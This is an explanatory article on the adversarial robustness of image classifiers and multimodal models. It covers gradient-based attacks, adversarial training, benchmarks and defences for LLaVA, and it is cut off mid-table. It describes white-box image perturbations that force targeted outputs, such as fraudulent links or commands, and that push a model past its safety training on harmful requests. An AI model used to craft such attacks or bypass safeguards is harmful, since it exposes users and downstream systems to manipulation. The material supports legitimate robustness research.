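# Robustness of large language models and multimodal models compared with earlier image classifiers

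## Two kinds of failure and the models compared

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and has found two kinds of failure. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Accuracy also falls without an attacker when the pictures come from a different source than the training data.

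Large language models, which write text, and multimodal models, which take pictures along with text, differ from image classifiers in their inputs and outputs. Determining whether they share the two failures therefore requires describing each kind of model and defining the failures in terms that apply to all of them.

### The models

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns one label from a list fixed before training. In the usual formal description, given in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the network computes a confidence score for each label and assigns the picture the label with the highest score. ImageNet, a data set many researchers use to train and test classifiers, has 1,000 labels in its standard form. A classifier trained on it assigns one of these labels to every picture, even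 when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. Errors are easy to count because each test picture comes with its correct label.

A language model works on tokens. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a token as a discrete unit of text, typically a word, a piece of a word or a single character; fragments such as "un", "der" and "stand" can each be one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

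p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The model writes an answer by picking a next token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives two ways to pick the token: take the most likely one every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With the random method, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

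Each step is thus a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. An answer takes many such steps, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. A change in the prompt that alters one early choice can change the rest of the answer.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, falls between the classifier and the multimodal model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. A batch of N pictures and their N captions has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the two vectors in each real pair and lowers it in the rest. Radford and colleagues used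 a batch size of 32,768, so each batch had 32,768 real pairs among more than a billion possible ones.

CLIP can then classify images. The user writes the category names as short texts, and CLIP assigns each image to the category whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The user can change the categories without retraining the model. CLIP also matters here because image encoders trained in this style are a common component of multimodal models.

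The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a typical multimodal model with three parts. A vision encoder from the CLIP-like SigLIP-2 family turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A small connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of the grid into one vector of the size the language model takes as input. The language model then processes these vectors along with the text. The team trained only the connecting network in the first phase and all three parts together in later phases. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) has the same layout with a different encoder.

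According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen3-VL's predecessor places the vectors from a picture in the language model's context like those of any other token. This matters for robustness because the picture vectors, unlike text tokens, don't have to come from a finite vocabulary. Someone who controls the picture can therefore shift them by very small amounts in a great many directions, which someone who can only type cannot do.

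Not every multimodal model fits the three-part description. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most still start from a pretrained vision encoder. They also report that the makers of Kimi K3 trained theirs from scratch together with the language model, and that some recent designs drop the encoder and feed image patches straight into the main network. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls the modular arrangement late fusion and uses early fusion only for models in which one network handles every kind of input as tokens from the start. A weakness in CLIP's image encoder is a reason to suspect models built around a similar encoder, but it is much weaker evidence about other multimodal models.

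### Local robustness

Write f for the model, x for an input, and d(x, x′) for a distance between two inputs. The model is locally robust at x, within the distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes the condition for a classifier with f(x) as the top-scoring label. This requires only that the label stay the same, so a model that gives x and all its neighbours the same wrong label satisfies it. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) instead names a label y and requires the network to give y throughout the neighbourhood. If y is the correct label, the output must stay correct, and this stricter condition is the one that matters to anyone relying on the answer. The two conditions are equivalent when the model labels x correctly.

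For images, d is most often the largest change to any single colour value, called the L∞ norm of x′ − x. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why the common budget is written as ε = 8/255. This budget lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3 per cent of the scale, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may change at once, some up and others down.

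The pictures in the neighbourhood look nearly the same, but there are far too many to test one by one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and each value has 17 permitted settings unless it is near an end of the scale. A picture with no values near the ends therefore has 17^150,528 permitted versions, a number with more than 185,000 digits. The attacker's budget, ε, also has a sensible upper limit. At ε = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, and no model can do better than guess.

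Katz and colleagues list two drawbacks of the definition. It covers one input at a time, so a model that is robust at one photograph of a dog may not be robust at the next. And the right ε differs between inputs, because a tiny change to a picture near the border between two categories may properly change its label. They also define a global version, which requires any two nearby inputs in a region to receive nearly the same confidences. This version avoids both problems but is much harder to check.

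The definition is even harder to apply to text. A word cannot be changed by 3 per cent, so researchers count edits instead. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts substituted tokens. A small count does not guarantee a small change in meaning. With images, researchers assume that a change within the budget ε leaves the correct answer the same, but in text, inserting the single word "not" can change the correct answer.

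One also has to decide what counts as a change in the output. Two answers can differ in every word and both be right, and under random sampling they may differ even when the prompt is the same. So f has to stand for something coarser than the exact text, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct, or whether a safety classifier (a model that labels text as harmful or harmless) returns the same label. For a multimodal model, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes as a function of a visual and a textual input together, one must also state which input may change, and by how much.

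### Threat models

Those choices are part of what security researchers call a threat model, a description of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences.

An attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, someone hiding a malicious program from a malware detector wants the label "benign". With language models, the goal may be an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. The attacker's capability is the perturbation budget, which consists of ε and the distance measure from the definition above. This budget must be limited, because an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would "succeed" even against a perfect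 classifier.

A white-box attacker knows the model and its defences completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may still keep a secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many commercial language models, so attackers of those models have less knowledge than attackers in the classifier literature.

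An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed within these limits and that the model gets wrong. A claim of robustness applies only to its threat model, so only an attack within that threat model can refute it. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may show that the claim is of little use, but not that it is false.

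### Distribution shift

The other kind of failure comes from distribution shift. The training data come from a probability distribution P over inputs and correct answers, while the data on which the model has to work come from a different distribution Q. This definition involves neither an attacker nor a small distance between inputs. Training is meant to produce a model with a low average error on P, but that does not by itself imply a low average error on Q.

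The data a model receives in use can differ from its training data in several ways. In covariate shift, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In label shift, the mix of answers changes, as when the training set is mostly cats but users send mostly dogs. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model from before 2023 that may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for.

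The Messi error differs in kind from the night-time one. The street at night contains the same cars, and a better model with the same training could have recognised them. But no model could have learned where Messi would go next from text written before the transfer. Counting both as failures under shift mixes a weakness in what the model learned with a fact it had no chance to learn.

Local robustness would not protect against either. A photograph of a street at night differs from one of the same street at noon by far more than 8 steps in most of its colour values, so it lies outside any perturbation budget that researchers normally set. A good score under distribution shift also does not rule out an adversarial example very close to an ordinary daytime picture.

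### Worst case and average case

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 999 of 1,000 randomly altered copies of a dog photograph, with every change within the budget. Random noise then causes an error only about once in a thousand tries, which is reassuring. But an attacker can still cause an error reliably, by searching for the one change that works and using it every time.

A perfect score on the thousand would not have settled the second question either. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of showing even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. If no change within the budget causes an error, then no random change within it does, but the converse does not hold.

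Measures of robustness often combine the two kinds of question. One that Carlini and colleagues describe is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

L is a penalty for a wrong output, and E is the average over test inputs x with correct answers y. The maximum is inside the average because inputs are drawn at random and the attacker then chooses the change to each one. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed, and robust accuracy is 1 minus this share. When ε is 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, and 1 minus that rate is clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

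Robustness can also be measured by how large a change an attacker needs to make. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages the size of the smallest change that flips each input's label, and defines a separate measure for uniform random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study an intermediate case called semi-random noise, which restricts changes to randomly chosen directions and measures the worst change within them.

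Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends largely on who supplies the input. Average performance may be enough for a camera on a factory line, because sensor noise is not designed to cause errors. A spam filter, however, receives messages from people who profit from its errors. Carlini and colleagues consider the worst case useful to study even when nobody is attacking, because a system that withstands a capable and determined adversary is unlikely to fail by accident.

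### Bounds from above and below

The average case is easy to estimate by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs. The worst case requires the maximum in the formula above, which usually can't be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers approach it from two sides.

An attack searches for an adversarial example. Finding one refutes local robustness at that input, but a failed search does not prove robustness, because the search may have been too short or badly set up. A defence can also obstruct the search without removing the adversarial examples, and Chen and colleagues warn that randomness in a defence can do this. The robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

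A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated region changes the output. It gives a lower bound on robustness, because a model may well be robust at inputs where the proof method is too weak to show it.

If a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of them, and a proof method certifies 35 others, then the robust accuracy on these pictures is between 35 and 60 per cent. The remaining 25 pictures are undecided. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better proof can only raise the lower bound. A new robust accuracy figure measured by attack alone therefore deserves suspicion, because later attacks can reduce it.

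The same reasoning applies to distance. If an attack succeeds on a picture at 6/255 and a certificate covers everything up to 2/255, the largest safe budget for that picture lies between the two. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a program for exact proofs about neural networks and uses it to narrow such gaps. The program checks whether an adversarial example exists at the middle distance, then repeats the step on the half that remains. This works only when the program can finish its search.

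A white-box attacker can do anything a less informed attacker can. As Chen and colleagues explain, robustness measured under a good white-box attack should therefore be higher than the true worst-case robustness but lower than the robustness measured under weaker attacks. Low robustness under a white-box attack does not imply that an attacker without access to the model's internals could do the same damage.

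Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the particular inputs for which someone has computed it, at the stated distance. One can compute a new certificate for each new input, but nobody has yet supplied the correct answer for that input, so the certificate can prove only that the output is stable, not that it is correct.

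## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers mislabel it. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem, searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Many of the altered pictures also fooled a second network trained on different data, so the errors were not just an accident of one training run.

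In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. An early suspicion had been nearly the opposite, that deep networks behave erratically between their training examples because they are highly nonlinear.

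### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "dog" as a weighted sum of the colour values in the picture:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

An attacker adds a change δ, in which no single δᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction. The score then moves by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker can treat each colour value separately, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, always by the full ε. In symbols δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), and the score rises by

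ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|).

For a picture with 150,528 colour values, weights that all have size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, changes with signs chosen to push the score in one direction move it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement (the standard deviation) is only 0.01 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.12. The chosen changes move the score nearly 400 times as far, although both sets alter every colour value by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the resolution of the picture.

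For small changes to a picture, a deep network's loss L, the penalty for a wrong output, behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the colour values. The gradient of L, which measures how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises, takes the place of w. The attacker adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called this the fast gradient sign method. In their best-known example, one such step makes a network label a picture of a panda "gibbon" with more than 99 per cent confidence.

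The success of single-step attacks is good evidence for the linear explanation of adversarial examples. If the loss curved sharply within the perturbation budget, a long step along the initial gradient would often fail. However, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time succeed more often than single-step attacks, which shows that the loss is only approximately linear.

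### Predictive but fragile features

The linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues offered a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that these patterns are real features of the data. Pictures of cats, for example, differ from pictures of dogs in faint regularities as well as in ears and muzzles. A network trained only for accuracy will use any regularity that predicts the label, including those that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change.

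In their main experiment, they slightly altered each picture in a training set until an ordinary network mislabelled it, then stored it with that wrong label. For example, a picture of a dog might be stored as "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. The new network labelled them correctly far more often than chance. Few of the training pictures labelled "cat" visibly showed cats, so the network must have learned something about cats from the small changes.

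This result shows that some adversarial changes, though not necessarily all, carry real information about the label, which is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples exploit meaningless flaws. It is compatible with the arithmetic of the linear account, which describes how an attacker exploits faint patterns once a network relies on them. The two explanations differ mostly in what they imply for a remedy. If the fragile features do help predict the label, a network that cannot use them should lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

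### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the network on attacked pictures. Aleksander Madry, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues set out its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The expression inside the minimum is the worst-case average loss that also serves to measure robustness. Adversarial training tries to make it small, in a loop:

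1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Add to each picture a random change within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a colour value has moved more than ε from its original setting, pull it back to the limit. Repeat the third and fourth steps several times.
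5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, then start again with a new batch.

The third and fourth steps make up projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the standard attack on trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, a common choice. Without the pull back to the limit, ten steps could move a colour value by 20/255. They estimate that, with the ten steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

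The inner maximum is the weak point of adversarial training, because ten steps of PGD find a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. A network can therefore reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by changing so that its gradient no longer leads the search to the adversarial examples that still exist. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and a test that uses the same kind of attack cannot distinguish it from robustness.

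### Defences that failed, and a common test

Many published defences scored well only because the tests were weak. Most of the comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as "airplane" and "frog", with 10,000 test pictures. In late 2020 the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, included four defences with clean accuracies between 89 and 94 per cent and robust accuracies between 0.00 and 1.35 per cent. A network with no defence has a robust accuracy of 0.00 per cent. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences, where peer reviewers hadn't caught the problem.

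The scores in that table came from AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks on each picture, and the picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD with different loss functions, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and a black-box attack called Square Attack. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it can succeed where the gradient is useless. AutoAttack's settings are fixed and it automatically checks whether an attack has converged, so the designers of a defence are unlikely to run a weak version by mistake.

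*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) illustrates the effect on 50 pictures with a well-known adversarially trained network. The network labels 46 of them correctly before any attack and 29 under ordinary PGD. AutoAttack's first attack leaves 27 correct and its second leaves 26, so robust accuracy is 52 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 58 under PGD. On the full test set, the network's robust accuracy is 59.53 per cent. Sound defences can also lose several points under AutoAttack. For another network on the list, the designers had reported 58 per cent, and AutoAttack found 53.42.

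AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in some defences, so the ranking restricts which ones it accepts. A defence must generally have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences without these properties often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

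*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask gradients with an extra component in front of the classifier. Square Attack can still break a single network of this kind, but it fails against a random mixture of several. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept about 91 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and almost none under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. RobustBench's rules would have excluded the mixture because its output is random. Without such a rule, AutoAttack alone would have given it a score far above the best in the field.

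RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of the networks on RobustBench, the network listed as the most robust on CIFAR-10 has 93.6 per cent clean accuracy and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This network is the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues with an added operation called MeanSparse. RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10 per cent, so the original network ranks first with 73.71 per cent.

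MeanSparse appears to add about 1.5 percentage points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under the stronger test. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where the MeanSparse network fell from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent on RobustBench, just below the 42.66 per cent of the network it modifies. These corrections are small compared with the collapses of 2020, but they are as large as the usual margin between a new defence's claimed record and the previous one.

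Robust accuracy has improved, though slowly. Under AutoAttack, the network of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best figure in the tables of available networks that Croce and colleagues publish had reached 65.87 per cent by late 2020 and is now 73.71 per cent. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large (4/255), the best is 59.68 per cent. The tables have no entry dated after 2024, so these records are about two years old. All the figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, since exact verification of networks this large is not practical.

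### What robustness costs in accuracy

A robust network's clean accuracy means little unless we know what an ordinary network achieves on the same task. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks then on RobustBench. The table gives the averages, in per cent, for the three data sets with L∞ budgets. The last two columns show how many percentage points clean accuracy falls below an ordinary network's.

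| Data set and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind an ordinary network of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and far more training data, advantages unrelated to robustness. Even this column is approximate, because for about half the networks Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a close relative. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100, the latter from just ten networks. The ImageNet matches were all exact. The remaining 20 networks, on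 CIFAR-10, resist changes whose combined size is limited, instead of the size of each change, and they trail similar ordinary networks by 3.50 points.

Among robust networks, there is no sign that the more robust ones are less accurate. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 average 93.65 per cent clean accuracy, well above the average for all 98. They tend to be larger and to be trained on more data, which helps both robustness and accuracy. Robust networks are less accurate only when compared with ordinarily trained ones, and that gap has narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust networks of 2019 averaged 62.56 per cent clean accuracy, and those of 2024 averaged 77.35 per cent.

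Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images. Dimitris Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss is unavoidable, and their theoretical analysis fits the idea that some features are predictive but fragile. Others hold that better training can remove the loss. The tables of Croce and colleagues suggest that at least part of it is avoidable. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 83.08 per cent clean accuracy and 41.80 per cent robust accuracy. The model with the highest robust accuracy reaches 75.22 per cent clean and 42.66 per cent robust. MixedNUTS is therefore almost eight points better on clean accuracy and less than one point worse on robust accuracy. The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-10, where MixedNUTS gains one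 and a half points of clean accuracy but loses four points of robust accuracy.

A robust network is protected against only one kind of change. It can do worse than an undefended network on images that no attacker has altered, such as photographs with added fog.

### Scaling laws and the limit near 90 per cent

Larger networks and more data have supplied much of the progress, which raises the possibility that more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, tested this on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones it reduces to

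L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E does not, so it sets a floor under the loss, and this floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), even with unlimited perfect training data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train.

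The formula did well within the range that Bartoldson and colleagues tested. It predicted the results for two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it. It also indicated that the previous record network was too large for its training budget. They trained a network less than a third the size with the same amount of computation and gained about a point of robust accuracy. Reaching 10³⁰ operations, however, means extending the curve over more than eight further powers of ten, for one family of networks and one training method. The figure is best read as an estimate of how far present methods are from the goal. Better algorithms could change it a great deal, as the researchers say.

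They then asked whether the limit from the scaling laws came from the formula or from the test itself. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these, and later the originals. If people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46 per cent, close to that limit.

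The reason is that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because no person confidently gave the original label and fewer than two of the four raters (three people and the language model GPT-4) gave it at all. In some of these, the object is unrecognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network; for example, one picture labelled "horse" no longer looks like a horse to them. The usual assumption that a change within 8/255 does not alter the correct label therefore fails for about 7 per cent of this test set.

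A change of only 3 per cent per colour value can alter what a person sees. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that this happens more easily when the attacker targets a robust network. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network that no longer relies on fragile features has to rely on visible ones, so an attack has to change something visible.

The human figure is rough. The three raters, all from the research team, are a small and unrepresentative sample. They also mislabelled some of the originals, so part of their error comes from pictures that were hard to begin with. The changes were not designed to fool people, who might do worse against an attack aimed at them. The close agreement between 90.46 per cent and the predicted limit may be partly luck.

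Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimated human ceiling from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent. The network remains about 17 points behind people.

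## Adversarial images shown to multimodal models

A multimodal model receives a picture as a grid of colour values, just as an image classifier does, so an attacker can change it in the same tiny steps. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also use the gradient to compute which changes would be most harmful. This calculation is longer than for a classifier because it runs from the output text back through the language model, the connecting network and the vision encoder to the pixels. It is still possible because each of these parts is differentiable, as a classifier is.

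The one step that isn't smooth is the choice of a token, which jumps from one word to another. The attacker gets round this by fixing a text in advance and working with the probability that the model assigns to it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for a picture x, a prompt p and a text y as

L(x, p, y) = −log P(y | x, p),

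where P is the probability of the whole text, and the attack as

max L(x + δ, p, y), over all δ such that every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where y is the correct answer. This is the inner maximum from the adversarial training of classifiers, with a sentence in place of a label, and projected gradient descent works on it as before.

An attacker who wants a particular output replaces y with that text and minimizes the loss. An ImageNet classifier has only 999 wrong labels to target, while a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token texts. The target can be a false news item, a link to a fraudulent website, or a command for a program that acts on the model's output.

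### White-box attacks on an ordinary encoder

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They chose six target texts and altered 25 photographs for each. With pixel changes limited to 2/255, which they judged completely imperceptible, LLaVA produced the target text word for word in all 150 cases. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a shorter test would have made the model look more robust than it is.

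Attacks that aim only to make the answer wrong work just as well. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5 per cent to 2.9 per cent at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. The average accuracy of CLIP alone, used as a classifier on 13 data sets, fell from 73.1 per cent to zero at 2/255, so the language model behind the encoder gave practically no protection.

### Two ways to train a robust encoder

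Schlarmann and colleagues repair a finished encoder. Their method, FARE, starts from a copy φ of CLIP's image encoder and keeps the original, φ₀, for reference. It adjusts φ to lower

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x.

FARE trains the new encoder to give every permitted attacked version of a picture nearly the same vector that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. The unaltered picture counts as one of the permitted versions, so its vector stays roughly the same. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into an existing multimodal model without retraining the rest. FARE needs no labels and takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

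In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead attack the model throughout training. They first train a CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on captioned pictures from the web, altering each picture so that it seems to match the wrong caption. This takes 5.76 billion training samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE uses, and about a week on a large cluster of Google's processors. In the second stage, LLaVA's instruction tuning, the model learns to answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues alter each picture to make the model predict the wrong next token, and train it to predict the right one anyway. They call the resulting model Δ²LLaVA, or Delta2.

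### How much robustness, and at what cost

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the three kinds of LLaVA. Under attack at 4/255, the model with the ordinary encoder has an average score of 1.0, the one with FARE scores 20.1, and Delta2 scores 61.5.

These averages combine two kinds of score, so they are not percentages of correct answers. Two of the four tests ask questions and are scored by accuracy. The other two ask for captions and are scored by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote. CIDEr can exceed 100; the ordinary LLaVA gets about 120 on unaltered pictures from COCO, one of the caption sets. On VQAv2, one of the question sets, the three models score 0, 23 and 61 per cent.

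The comparison also favours Delta2, which was trained with a budget of 8/255 and the FARE model with 2/255, while the test used 4/255. The first two rows of figures match those of Schlarmann and colleagues. The third matches those of Wang and colleagues, who used different test pictures and warn against comparing the two sets directly. Wang and colleagues also tested a FARE encoder trained with a budget of 4/255 on the same pictures as their own models. The table gives the average of the same four scores in their tests.

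| Model | Unaltered pictures | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE (4/255) | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Delta2, tuned at 4/255 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 47.6 |
| Delta2, tuned at 8/255 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

Delta2 still scores about twice as high as FARE at 4/255, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the encoder. ΔCLIP reaches 62.9 with ordinary tuning. Adversarial tuning adds little or nothing at 4/255 and about five points at 8/255.

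FARE loses 5.1 points of clean accuracy on VQAv2 and 10.8 on TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the picture. ΔCLIP shows no loss in the table, but it is larger than the ordinary encoder there and takes pictures at a higher resolution. Compared with an ordinary encoder at the same resolution, ΔCLIP loses about one point on each question set, and Delta2 tuned at 8/255 loses about seven. ΔCLIP's larger size may hide some further loss.

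Robust encoders also stop most targeted attacks, but they become less reliable as the perturbation grows. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FARE and Delta2 resisted every targeted attack at 4/255. At 16/255, attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of pictures against FARE and 3.3 per cent (two of 60) against the stronger Delta2. Malik and colleagues, who ran twice as many attack steps, found that most targeted attacks on FARE already succeeded at 8/255.

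Some successful attacks on Delta2 leave visible fragments of the target text in the picture. In one test, McDonald and colleagues tried to make the model call a football a cube, using a perturbation budget of 64/255. The attack on Delta2 gave the ball a box-like shape, while the same attack on the ordinary LLaVA added what looks like noise and left the ball round. Attacks on robust image classifiers also tend to make visible changes.

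Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether a white-box attacker could alter an image to get past the model's safety training. With an ordinary encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 harmful requests without an attack and to 24 when the attacker could change the image by up to 16/255. With the FARE encoder, the number rose only from 13 to 15 at the same limit, but reached 23 at 64/255. The researchers call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

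### Which encoders pass on their robustness

FARE and ΔCLIP differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which of those differences explains their results. Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA with each of eight encoders and attacked every model at 8/255. The table shows five of these models. Caption scores are CIDEr scores averaged over two data sets, and question scores are percentage accuracies averaged over four.

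| Encoder | Data for adversarial training | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
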